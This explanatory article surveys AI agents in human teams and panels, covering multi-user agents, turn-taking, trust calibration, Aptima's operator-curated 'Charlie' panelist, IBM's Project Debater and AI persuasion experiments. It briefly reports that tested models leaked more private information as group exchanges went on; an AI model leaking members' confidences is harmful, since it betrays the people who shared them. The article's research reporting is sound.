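# AI agents as members of human teams, panels and brainstorming sessions

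## What it means for an AI to take part in a group

An AI agent is a program that can speak or take actions without a person prompting it each time. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI teammate is an AI agent that several people share as a participant in their group. It might post in their chat, speak through a loudspeaker in their meeting, or edit their documents. Companies, universities and conference organisers have tried AI teammates, and researchers have measured the results in some cases. Those results depend a good deal on the agent's job and on what the researchers compared the group with.

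Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, list the abilities that set agents apart from older software: planning a task in several steps, explaining their output, sustaining a long exchange, revising their own work, and acting without an instruction for every step. They add that an AI, unlike a human colleague, cannot bear full responsibility for a decision, which leaves the group to decide who does.

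### One agent, several people

A private chatbot has one user, and nobody else reads its replies. In a group, several people address the same agent, sometimes with incompatible requests. For example, one colleague might ask it to send the meeting notes to the whole department while another asks it to share them only with the people who attended.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the difficulty to training. The conversations that models learn from have a single slot for "the user". When three people talk to a model, the software typically puts their names in front of their messages and packs everything into that one slot. Training on human ratings then boils everyone's preferences down to one score. Yang and colleagues write the group's problem as a sum. Each person *i* gets some benefit Uᵢ(a) if the agent takes action *a*, and each person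 has a weight wᵢ. The agent should pick the action that makes

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

as large as possible, without breaking the rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. With a private chatbot there is only one term, and the weights stop mattering.

One study tested 26 models on three office tasks: sorting out conflicting orders (a chief executive halts a project while an engineer asks to carry on and blog about it), guarding a salary database, and finding a time for a meeting. The models often lost track of whose request took priority. They leaked more private information as the exchanges went on, and they were slow to ask for missing information. The users in the database and meeting tasks were simulated, and the weights and rules were fixed in advance. Real groups rarely fix these in advance, so the problem is probably harder in practice.

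What the agent writes also reaches everyone in the group, so a mistake can mislead all of them rather than one person, and the agent can reveal something a member told it in confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes one safeguard, which was to keep ChatGPT from using anyone's personal memory or forming new memories in a group chat. OpenAI also trained it to judge from the flow of conversation when to reply or stay quiet, though anyone could call on it by name. The company stopped people from creating new group chats on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives a simpler product as the reason and offers no usage figures, so the closure is weak evidence about whether groups wanted the feature.

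A proactive agent decides for itself when to speak or act, which turns out to be hard. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the question of when to speak separately from what to say. They had 89 people chat by text in groups of two to four about a research topic or a trip they might take. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped. Each group then marked where in the transcript each message should have gone: the best turn, the range of acceptable turns, or nowhere. Fifteen models, run in 28 configurations, were given the same messages to place.

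When the models could read the whole conversation first, 57.8% of their placements matched some participant's best turn. When they saw the chat one turn at a time, as an agent in a live meeting would, that fell to 19.0%. Of these live placements, 46.4% came before any participant would have accepted the message, and only 1.0% came too late for everyone. The models may have spoken too early because they almost never considered waiting in their written reasoning. In 92.8% of cases, they justified speaking only by saying that the message was relevant to the current turn.

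This should be read cautiously, because people also found the task hard. When Wang and colleagues gave the live task to people who had not been in the conversations, they scored 23.7%, and 39.7% of their placements were premature. The best single model configuration scored 32.8%. Even the participants matched one another's best turn only 40.6% of the time, although they landed inside one another's acceptable range about three times in four. So a good part of the difficulty is not knowing what the group will say next, which is also a problem for a human newcomer.

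### The jobs an agent can hold

The simplest role is the assistant, which answers questions and does small tasks on request, such as looking things up or summarising text. The job changes little when several people share the assistant, except that their requests have to be put in order.

A contributor adds its own material, such as facts, ideas or arguments, and the group treats this material as it would anyone else's. For example, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added proactive agents to the live discussions of small forecasting teams. For each question, they randomly assigned agents to half of the groups and compared those groups with all-human groups of equal size.

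A facilitator guides a group's discussion without arguing for an answer. It may invite someone who has not spoken to contribute, or point out that the group has drifted off its question. Chatbots in group conversations have usually had this role, according to a survey discussed in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025). The paper also suggests that one agent could switch between facilitating, mediating and challenging a consensus as a discussion develops. That might be useful, but members would have to work out which role it was playing at any moment.

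An AI member can also have its own tasks, which the others depend on it to do. In one experiment, an AI navigator planned the route for a drone crew while one human flew the drone and another took photographs. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes a program called Team Agent, which had its own account in the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Team Agent also falls near this end of the range.

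Some agents don't fit neatly into any of these roles. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) mentions a devil's advocate that voices counterarguments on behalf of a minority, and agents that attend meetings in place of an absent person, using that person's face and voice. An agent's role determines what counts as success. For example, a facilitator that talks the group into the right answer has failed at facilitating, even if the group is pleased with the result.

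### What researchers have studied under the name of teams

Much of the literature on "human-AI teams" studies something narrower than a group that includes an agent. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments in 53 papers, all from before April 2025. It sorts the experiments by how the members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led, and how information flowed.

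Thirty-four of the papers paired one human with one AI, seven put two humans with an AI, and six put a larger group of humans with an AI. The largest cluster, 18 studies, used what Hughes and Habli call the AI Assistant, in which the system makes a recommendation and one person accepts, changes or rejects it. In a typical case, the AI labels a photograph of a dog with a breed, and a person who could do the whole task alone decides whether to keep the label.

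Hughes and Habli then applied the field's own definition strictly, requiring that the AI have distinct abilities and that people regard it as a teammate. This would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%. Eighteen of these are the AI Assistant studies, where it is hard to say what makes the system more than a tool. In the other seven, the human and the AI did the same job, such as driving cars in the football video game *Rocket League*, so the AI contributed nothing unique. The exclusion of these seven seems to be a problem with the definition more than with the studies, since two human strikers with the same skills are still teammates.

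A finding about one person and one recommender may therefore not carry over to five people and a shared agent, where leadership is spread out and everyone hears everything. Hughes and Habli searched only for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and one of them did all the coding, so their counts may not be exact. But Schmutz, Outland and colleagues had already complained in *AI-teaming* (2024), a review from organisational psychology, that many of the AI team members in experiments are better seen as tools.

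### The dispute over "teammate"

The fullest defence of calling an AI a "teammate" comes from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), which a committee of 11 researchers wrote for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It defines a team as members who depend on one another, each have a role and work towards a shared goal. A soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but neither carries out a role with any independence. The committee argued that an AI can, as a search dog does. Calling it a teammate does not make it human or equal to a human, and does not take control away from people. The committee thought that humans should generally have authority over the AI, and it advised against giving AI systems human-like features because such features are misleading.

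Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long studied how people use computers, thinks the word "teammate" is misleading. In a passage that the National Academies quote, he asks whether designers can deliver on the image of a teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He would call these systems supertools, tele-bots or active appliances, names that make it clear that the system works for the person. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) also reports his point that people who set out to build a teammate tend to copy human abilities, when they could be exploiting what computers do well and humans do badly. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes his position that talk of teammates blurs responsibility, while treating AI as a tool leaves responsibility with the user.

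According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, Shneiderman holds the minority view. Critics reply that supporters of his view illustrate it with simple cases, while the teammate idea is meant for complicated work in which people and machines act in parallel.

Both camps want people in charge, and both warn against pretending that the machine is a person. They disagree about whether "teammate", which researchers define by function, will keep that meaning in an office, where the word has always meant someone who has obligations to you and can take the blame. The committee's definition is workable for describing experiments, but the members of a group may not understand the word that way.

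### Calibrated trust

The National Academies, following earlier research, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task. For example, an agent in a planning meeting might get hotel prices right 95 times in 100 but correctly recall who promised what only 60 times in 100. A group with calibrated trust would accept the agent's prices but check its recollections of promises. Accepting both without checking would be over-reliance. Ignoring the prices as well because of one false recollection would be under-use, since the group would lose good information.

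The National Academies point out that calibration alone does not make a team perform well. If the people and the machine tend to fail on the same questions, it makes little difference whose answer the group takes. It can also make sense to give an agent a job it does somewhat worse than a person would, because this frees the person for something more important.

Most studies measure one person's trust in one system. In a group, reputation and gossip also affect trust, so one person's bad experience with an AI can put off colleagues who have had none themselves. Schmutz and colleagues found that trust in AI team members tends to decline over time because people overestimate the AI at the start, whereas trust among human team members tends to grow. In one chess study, however, people trusted an AI's suggestions more than a human's, presumably because everyone knows that chess programs are better.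 Shneiderman could cite the general decline in trust to support his view, although it does not show that the word "teammate" caused the inflated expectations.

### Synergy, and the choice of comparison

Synergy means that people and AI perform better together than either would alone. The National Academies expect this of an effective human-AI team, and a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations used the same standard, but many announcements of success are based on a lower one.

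Suppose people alone score 60 on a 100-question quiz, an AI alone scores 75, and the people and the AI together score 70. The group scores ten points more than the people alone, so a company could truthfully advertise a 17% improvement. But the group scores five points less than the AI alone, so there is no synergy, and if only the score mattered, the group should have submitted the AI's answers. If the AI alone had scored 55 instead, the group's 70 would show a synergy of ten points, because the best score without collaboration would be the people's 60.

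It also matters whether the first number comes from people working separately or together. If 60 is the average of three people who worked separately, the same three might well reach 72 by discussing the questions. The group with the AI then scores higher than its average member but lower than the same group without the AI. An experiment that compares a person with AI to a person without it cannot detect this.

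A group might still prefer 70 to 75, since whoever has to answer for the decision may want a part in making it. But the stricter comparison is hard to pass. Schmutz and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated emergency in which all-AI teams did best and mixed teams did worst, below the all-human teams. In another, researchers replaced one human player in a video game with an AI. Coordination failures rose and performance fell, partly because the remaining humans made less effort. AI support does usually improve medical diagnosis, and mixed teams have done well at chess. These experiments also used much weaker systems than those of 2026, and better models may well fix the coordination failures. It is less clear that they would fix the drop in human effort, which could get worse as the agent gets better.

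## Charlie, an AI panelist at a 2019 conference

On December 4, 2019, four humans and an AI program named Charlie discussed the future of AI in education and training on a panel in Florida. The 95-minute panel was part of I/ITSEC, a large yearly conference on training and simulation, and had an audience of more than 300 people. Aptima, an American research company, had built Charlie on a language model and put it on stage as a 32-inch screen mounted on a chair.

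Aptima's *I/ITSEC Human-AI Panel Imagines the Future of Learning & Training* lists the human panelists as an Air Force colonel, the director of a distributed learning programme, a university learning scientist and a company founder. Daniel Serfaty, Aptima's founder and chief executive, moderated. According to Aptima's *Fast Company Team of the Year* (2020), the idea for Charlie came up while the company was organising the panel, and the team wanted people to think of AI as a potential peer and not just a tool. Charlie was therefore a demonstration meant to promote that view, and nearly all the evidence about it comes from Aptima itself.

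The most detailed account is *Hello World! I am Charlie, an Artificially Intelligent Conference Panelist* (2021), a conference paper by Cummings, Mullins and two other Aptima engineers. They call Charlie "human-augmented" because two operators worked it behind the scenes throughout the panel.

### From speech to text and back

Charlie could not hear the discussion, so one operator listened and typed it in. The team could not connect to the room's soundboard, and the venue's internet connection was too slow for automatic transcription. The typing had to be accurate because the model began to produce typos and nonsense when the transcript contained them.

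The software formatted the transcript like a play script, with labels for a host and a panelist, and ended it with the panelist's label. The underlying model, GPT-2, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, so a script that stopped at the panelist's label was likely to continue with a panelist's reply. The operator therefore did not have to write the start of each sentence for Charlie, and the model could respond to what others had said instead of continuing its own last remark.

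Charlie ran two versions of GPT-2 side by side. One was the base model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI had released it on November 5, a month before the panel, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI said at the time that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, citing a survey by Cornell University researchers.

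Aptima had fine-tuned the other version by further training a finished model on a narrower set of texts, 3,121 abstracts from 30 years of I/ITSEC papers. The team chose abstracts because they give an overview without the technical detail, much as a panelist would, and it cut everything in parentheses to remove the citations. This left about 5.6 megabytes of text, and the model stopped improving after roughly 3,000 training steps. In its announcement, Aptima said Charlie had digested the conference's "full library" of proceedings and journals, which is much more than the abstracts.

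Both models picked each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much. If the model gives the possible next words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it picks word *i* with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

If a model has two possible next words, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, it picks them in those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the likelier word's share rises to about 94%, so the text becomes more predictable. For the panel, the team used a temperature of 1 and let the models pick from their whole vocabulary, which made the text more varied but also produced more pointless sentences.

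Each model wrote until it had finished a sentence. A filter then deleted phrases that belong in a publication, such as "in this paper", along with stray symbols and foul language. The second operator saw a list of eight candidate sentences, four from each model, with the newest in the strongest colour. This operator could save a sentence for later or click on it to add it to Charlie's answer. A click also prompted the models to produce new candidates that followed on from the chosen sentence. When the operators were satisfied, they pressed a button marked "speak". Amazon's text-to-speech service then read the answer aloud through the same sound system that carried the human panelists' voices.

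The team first tried to run Charlie with one operator. In rehearsals, no one working alone could type the discussion, read and combine the candidates, and change the display on stage without keeping the panel waiting too long. Cummings and colleagues therefore split the control screen between two operators. The one on the left typed, while the one on the right read candidates, saved the promising ones and told the typist when to stop so they could put an answer together.

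### What the operators kept

During the panel, the models produced 2,098 responses to 268 prompts, or just under eight per prompt. The operators kept 42 of these (2%) and combined them into 10 spoken answers averaging about four sentences. The base model generated 23 of the 42 sentences and the fine-tuned model generated 19.

The 2% figure shows how much choice the operators had. They could also steer the output, since every sentence they picked shaped the candidates that came next. The figure doesn't measure how good the sentences were, because the models kept producing candidates while other people were talking and Charlie couldn't speak. Even if all eight candidates had been excellent every time, an operator who took one from each batch would have kept only 13%.

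Cummings and colleagues print only one answer in full, a reply to someone who asked how to help build trust in AI systems. The base model and the fine-tuned model each wrote four of its eight sentences. The base model opened with "This is a difficult question to answer", and the fine-tuned model followed with "I think trust will evolve over time". At one point the base model's "It's a long ways off" is followed immediately by the fine-tuned model's "It won't happen overnight", which repeats the point. The fine-tuned model also wrote the line that people remembered, "Just get over the fear of machines taking over".

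Choosing one of eight sentences, eight times in a row, allows 8⁸ different answers, or nearly 17 million. The operators looked at only a tiny fraction of them, but a coherent answer is much less surprising when a person has checked that each sentence follows from the one before.

The team had expected the base model to supply general talk and the fine-tuned model to supply expertise about training. In the sentences the operators kept, both models supplied some of both. The answer on trust does not discuss training or simulation, and it makes few, if any, claims that a listener could check. This was less of a problem on a panel than it would have been elsewhere, because panelists are free to speculate. Cummings and colleagues chose a panel partly for that reason, since they could not rely on GPT-2 for facts.

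### Four designs for the screen

An agent's embodiment is its visible and audible form in the room or on the screen. Charlie's embodiment had to help with turn-taking, the way participants settle who speaks next and when. People do this largely without words, by leaning forward, catching someone's eye or drawing a breath. When one person stops talking in a two-person conversation, it is clear who speaks next, but in a group it isn't. As *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) notes, people tend to pause for longer within their own turns than between speakers, so software that waits for a silence will often interrupt. Charlie's operators could watch and listen for these cues, but the audience and the other panelists could tell what Charlie was about to do only from the screen.

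The first design was a blank white screen that gained a yellow border while Charlie prepared an answer. When Charlie spoke, the border turned green and the words appeared in the middle. The colleagues who tested it found the text distracting and pointed out that nobody expects a human panelist to display their words. The colours meant nothing to them, they could not tell the borders apart from a distance, and Charlie seemed absent when the screen was blank.

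For the second design, the team filmed a person making hand gestures for listening, thinking and speaking, and stylised the film. This solved the problem of presence, and the gestures were easy to tell apart. But the testers found the film uncanny and worried that an audience would think a human was coming up with the statements. The worry was reasonable, although humans did choose every sentence.

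The third design was a slowly rotating blue ellipse whose edge rippled and whose colour deepened as Charlie went from listening to thinking to speaking. It was no longer uncanny or distracting, but the changes were too subtle to make out from the back of a room. The fourth and final design exaggerated them and added a new signal for when Charlie had something ready to say and nobody had called on it. The table lists the signals and how long Charlie spent in each state on the day, from Cummings and colleagues' log.

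| State | What the screen showed | Total time | Average spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (listening) | A small, pale blue circle | 61 minutes | not given |
| Thinking | A larger circle with a moving border that chased its own tail | 18 minutes | 106 seconds |
| Waiting to interject | A yellow circle with a complete border | 11 minutes | 112 seconds |
| Speaking | The largest and deepest blue circle, changing size with the speech | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |

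The second state was called "thinking," but it covered both the time the models took to write candidates and the time two people took to read them and put them in order.

The yellow signal seems to be the most useful idea in the project. It lets Charlie show that it has something to say, and the moderator decides when it speaks. An agent that can only speak or stay silent interrupts people when it comes in too early, as the models in Wang and colleagues' test often did. If it can signal that it is ready, a premature contribution disrupts the group little, because the moderator can let it wait.

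### Waiting for a turn

Charlie waited a total of eleven minutes, an average of 112 seconds at a time, which comes to about six waits. Two of them, from minute 21 to 24 and from minute 55 to 60, took up about eight of the eleven minutes, so the others were probably under a minute each. At minute 79, during questions from the audience, Charlie's circle turned yellow, but the conversation moved on and Charlie didn't make the remark.

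Cummings and colleagues regard the long waits as a sign of normal behaviour, since human panelists also have to hold back when they want to jump in. That is plausible, but they didn't time the human panelists, so there is nothing to compare the waits with. The length of a wait also depended on Serfaty, who could call on Charlie or leave it waiting. The lost remark at minute 79 points to a weakness of the method. A remark gets stale while Charlie waits to speak, and someone has to decide whether it is still worth making. The operators could do that on this panel, but an agent without operators would have to keep checking its own remark against the conversation.

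Charlie's delays before speaking were long by human standards. A person who took 106 seconds to begin an answer would normally lose their turn. The team relied on earlier chatbot research suggesting that people tolerate delays if they can see what the system is doing, and the panel is at least consistent with that. In most exchanges, the other panelists could keep talking until Charlie was ready.

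Aptima wanted Charlie to contribute as an equal and gave it about as much space on stage as a person. Charlie spoke for five minutes, while an even split among the six participants, including the moderator, would have given each almost 16.

### What the panel proved

The panel showed that in 2019 a language model could produce good enough sentences, quickly enough, for two practised people to build panel answers from them live. Until then, people had mostly seen GPT-2 used for short stories, poems and scripts, which did not have to be written in real time.

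Charlie's appearance did not prove that GPT-2 could perform as well as the human panelists. In a 2020 interview on Aptima's podcast, MINDWORKS, the company's head of AI, Nathan Schurr, contrasted Charlie with those earlier samples. He said their makers had generated hundreds or thousands of texts and shown the best ones, and "we can't do that in real time". Charlie's operators certainly had less time to pick, but they still picked 42 sentences out of 2,098.

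Cummings and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would have helped show how much of Charlie's performance came from the model and how much from the operators. The team could have built answers from the first candidate on the list every time and asked people to rate them against the answers the operators assembled. It could also have had the operators type their own replies, to find out whether the model gave the panel anything that two well-informed engineers would not have. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much each contributed. My guess is that most of the surprising material came from the model, and that the answers made sense mostly because of the operators.

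In its announcement, Aptima called Charlie's contribution "entirely new and unscripted". Members of the team later wrote, in a chapter of Lawless, Mittu and colleagues' *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that they had allowed Charlie the same preparation as a human panelist, including having answers ready for likely questions. That rule is fair, but they do not say how many of the ten answers drew on this preparation, so the panel is weaker evidence of improvisation than the announcement suggests.

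The operators decided when the circle turned yellow, and the moderator decided when Charlie spoke. The panel tested whether people could follow the signals, but could not test whether a program could time them appropriately. Later researchers have studied that problem separately. *Inner Thoughts*, for example, describes an attempt to model an agent's own motivation to speak.

The evidence on acceptance comes mostly from Serfaty. He said he was most surprised by how smoothly the human panelists dealt with Charlie, picking up on its remarks and asking it questions. In the full-length edition of the MINDWORKS interview, he added that they had never seen or interacted with Charlie before. This conflicts with the engineers' paper, in which Cummings and colleagues describe two dress rehearsals in front of a live audience, one of them with the same panelists who later appeared at I/ITSEC. Serfaty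 had practised too, and said he had learned to take his cues from the display. According to the chapter, a moderator also needs to learn which kinds of question Charlie answers well.

The panel shows how a prepared group treated Charlie, not how strangers would. The preparation doesn't make the smoothness fake, since people also work better with colleagues they have met. Aptima reports no audience survey and no count of how often panelists took up Charlie's points. Aptima's *World's First AI Employee* claims that Charlie "blended into the discussion as just another panel member", but its only support is Serfaty's own remark.

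### Podcasts and an edited farewell

The only account from outside Aptima, Federal News Network's *Artificial intelligence*, describes a March 2020 radio programme and podcast in which Charlie joined the host, John Gilroy, by phone about halfway through an interview. There were glitches and delays, but Charlie answered a question and then put one to another guest, Aptima's chief scientist. The only other guest, Serfaty, was also from Aptima, so Gilroy was the only outside participant.

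Charlie next appeared on MINDWORKS, which Serfaty hosts and Aptima (2020) launched that September. This time Charlie's voice told listeners about the operators, explaining in its opening statement that some of the team were "managing me and transcribing for me now" and that everything after the introduction would be its own. In the days before, the team had lowered Charlie's temperature setting because the earlier one made it wander too much for a focused conversation. One answer took so long that Serfaty began to worry, and it arrived only after a team member stepped in.

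The two versions of this interview end differently. In the original MINDWORKS broadcast, Serfaty says goodbye and Charlie replies with a warm farewell of several sentences. Serfaty calls it touching and asks Patrick Cummings, the lead engineer, how Charlie came up with it. Cummings explains that Charlie produces a reasonable response to whatever someone has just said.

In the full-length edition of MINDWORKS, Charlie's reply was a single sentence, "I really enjoyed our conversation." Cummings then asked whether he could add one more thing that they might "cut in right after", and Charlie's voice delivered the rest. The model may well have written those words, as the team had a rule against editing its text. But Cummings decided that Charlie should say more, and listeners to the first broadcast could not have known that. It was a small edit to a friendly interview, but it made Charlie seem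 more responsive just before the host asked about its responsiveness.

### The principle of recognition

In its chapter in Lawless and colleagues' book, the team argues that the key to working with AI is to "recognize" it, in three dictionary senses of the word. The first is to accept that someone is entitled to be heard, so Charlie had its own place on stage and its own channel in the sound system. The second is to show appreciation, so the team listed Charlie as a co-author. The third is to know someone from before, so Charlie kept the same name and appearance from one event to the next, which let colleagues learn its strengths and weaknesses.

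The last of these has the most practical value. A group can learn how much to trust an agent only by meeting the same agent repeatedly, and a stable name helps with that as long as the system behind it stays much the same. Charlie's system changed because the team kept replacing its models as better ones came out, so a colleague's experience from the spring could be out of date by the autumn. The co-authorship is harder to defend, since an AI cannot answer for a chapter's mistakes.

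Charlie's passages in the chapter appear in boxes, and the team did not change their wording. Much as on the panel, the model offered several possible next sentences, a person picked the best, and the model continued from there. Aptima also used Charlie to write a paragraph of a winning research proposal to the US Office of Naval Research and to take part in a brainstorming workshop with four people. By then automatic transcription had replaced the typist, and one operator was enough. Current speech systems can listen and reply without an operator.

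The authors distinguish between an AI that is a team member by itself and one that forms a single member together with a human. On the I/ITSEC panel, Charlie was plainly the second kind, since two engineers and two models shared its seat. The authors hoped to make Charlie more independent by letting it choose its own sentences. They also hoped to drop the boxes eventually, because readers of a co-written text don't expect to learn who wrote which part. Schurr likewise said on MINDWORKS that it doesn't matter whether you or Charlie had the great idea if you can't tell.

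He may be right about a proposal or a chapter, because the reader mainly wants the text to be good. But a demonstration is meant to show what the AI can do, and it can't do that if nobody knows which part was the AI's.

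## AI speakers before live audiences since Charlie

On February 11, 2019, ten months before Charlie's I/ITSEC panel, IBM's Project Debater argued against Harish Natarajan, a former European universities debating champion, in San Francisco. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the live audience at about 800. IBM had spent seven years building the system for that one format. Most later AI speakers have run on general-purpose chatbots, which take far less work to put on stage, and their organisers have also usually measured less.

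### IBM's Project Debater

IBM's debating software, Project Debater, argued for the motion that the government should subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare. They then took turns, each giving two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two minutes. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software put its speeches together.

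Charlie's models wrote new sentences for people to choose from, whereas Project Debater itself chose the sentences, most of which people had written. Before the event, it had split some 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them. Once given the motion, it searched the index for claims and evidence, ranked what it found, and classified each sentence as for or against. It also drew on a library of general arguments that people had written or edited, such as that banning a product can create a black market. It then removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template, and a synthetic voice read out the result.

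To prepare rebuttals, the software listed claims that the opponent might make and found a reply to each. While Natarajan spoke, speech recognition transcribed his words, and other programs checked which of the listed claims he had made. The system could therefore answer little outside this list, except with some stock replies triggered by words like "harmful".

Across 78 test motions, newspaper sentences made up 41.8% of the system's output, the library 27.0%, stock phrases 17.6% and rebuttals the rest. IBM's staff had written or edited the library and stock phrases, nearly 45% of the words, before anyone announced a motion. The greeting to the opponent was also scripted, and IBM told the audience so, but nobody picked sentences for the system during the debate.

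The audience voted before and after the debate, and whoever gained more votes won. The Jakarta Post (2019) reports that support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. Natarajan, who argued against subsidies, won by 17 points.

As Slonim and colleagues point out, the starting vote favoured Natarajan, who had 87% of the audience left to win over, while Project Debater had only 21%. A lopsided start also makes random switching look like persuasion. If a quarter of each camp had swapped sides at random, the vote would have ended at about 62% to 30%, almost exactly the real result. That much random switching is unlikely, but it could easily account for some of Natarajan's 17-point gain.

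The audience favored Project Debater on another question. Almost 60% said it had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and only 20% said so of Natarajan (Synced, 2019). The rule for deciding the winner was set beforehand, which matters because IBM could otherwise have chosen the measure afterwards to make either side the winner.

IBM's lower-profile tests are better evidence of what Project Debater could do. Raters read opening speeches on 78 motions without knowing where they came from. They scored Project Debater somewhat below human experts but above every other automatic system, including a version of GPT-2, the model behind Charlie. In a test with two speeches per motion, its average score for a "decent performance" was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78. Its failures could be odd; when asked to support artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock.

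In November 2019, IBM tried the software in a more cooperative role, assisting two human teams in a Cambridge Union debate over whether AI will do more harm than good (Fortune, 2019).

### Chatbots on stage

In January 2023, students at Northwestern University started building Elizabeth, an avatar that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it appeared on an online panel on April 26. They connected speech recognition, the language model, a synthetic voice and an animated face. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Student-Designed Avatar Makes Public Debut at Panel, Theatrical Production Is Next*, the students made the face grey and hairless because they did not want it to pass for human.

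The students controlled Elizabeth mainly through prompts describing who it was and how it should talk, but this control was imprecise. When one student asked for filler words like "um", Elizabeth began every sentence with "ah". It filled one delay by explaining the cause. The moderator, Kristian Hammond, asked it the same questions as the human panelists, so their answers could have been compared, but nobody seems to have scored them. Hammond was also the students' adviser, and Charlie's moderator likewise ran the company that built Charlie.

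There is even less evidence from a healthcare education conference in Liverpool that had an AI panelist. Morgan, a consultant at the charity Advance HE, wrote about the panelist afterwards in an article published by the charity. The article recommends building a bot around the conference theme, telling delegates that it is an AI and asking them for feedback, but it reports no feedback from Liverpool.

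In *Wait, That's My Mic!*, a speaker named Anand describes trying several ways to have ChatGPT as his co-panelist at an event for students. One voice mode let him interrupt but replied the moment he paused, and muting it made the app hang. He settled on an older mode that transcribed his speech and sent the text to a slower, stronger model. The lag bothered him less than the interruptions because it felt as if the model was thinking.

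The best-documented recent example is a mock trial at the University of North Carolina on October 24, 2025, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, based it on a case he had defended, in which a Black 17-year-old was accused of aiding a schoolmate's robbery by standing nearby. Law students argued both sides. Cade reports in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* that a librarian transcribed the arguments and testimony and passed the text to the models. They deliberated for almost 13 minutes and acquitted the defendant. ChatGPT had leaned towards a guilty verdict until it received the other models' responses.

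In the real case, the judge convicted and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The difference between that verdict and the acquittal doesn't tell us which was right. Kennedy knew the case as a defence lawyer, so his version may have favoured the defence, and no human jury heard the same performance. The organisers could have run the deliberation 50 times on the same transcript to see how often ChatGPT's first opinion prevailed. With a single run, we can't tell whether a conviction was almost as likely.

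The AI jurors also missed part of the trial because they received only a transcript. The student prosecutor told Cade that she had paid attention to her own tone of voice and body language throughout, which the jurors could not hear or see. According to UNC School of Law, another law professor said at the panel afterwards that AI jurors would probably never ask why the incident was a criminal case at all.

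Cal State San Bernardino held a looser event, in which ChatGPT's voice debated Vincent Nestler, a cybersecurity professor, before nearly 200 people. ChatGPT took the optimistic side on AI. When it said that "we" could guide the technology, Nestler kept asking who "we" were. During audience questions, ChatGPT advised a student who had found that some sources an AI listed did not exist to check any citation it gave. The university's account does not mention a vote or identify who operated the voice.

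### How to judge a stage demonstration

These events suggest some questions to ask before drawing conclusions from a performance:

- **What did people write beforehand?** This includes stock phrases, prepared answers and the prompt. A prompt that assigns a character and an opinion has already settled a good deal of what the audience will hear.
- **Who chose the words on the day, and from how many candidates?** With Charlie it was the operators, and with Project Debater it was the software.
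- **What reached the AI?** It might have been the live sound, a typed transcript or a list of questions. A model that gets a clean transcript has not shown that it can follow a room.
- **Did anyone outside the team get to surprise it?** A question from a sceptical stranger is worth more than ten from the moderator who helped build the system.
- **Who decided when it spoke?** If the moderator always called on it by name, the event did not test its timing.
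- **Did the organisers choose the measure of success in advance?** Some kinds of performance make this easier. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy with language models, points to researchers who measured audience laughter with microphones. A panel has no such obvious signal.
- **What would have happened otherwise?** The same slot could go to a human, a weaker model or a second run of the same model. Hardly any organisers try this, although a second run costs almost nothing.

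An event can do badly on all of these and still be a good evening out. It just tells us little about the AI.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without seeing the debaters' names. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally did better than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about equally well on most measures of substance.

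*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and measured whether people changed their minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

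The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 points |
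| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | A prompt to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

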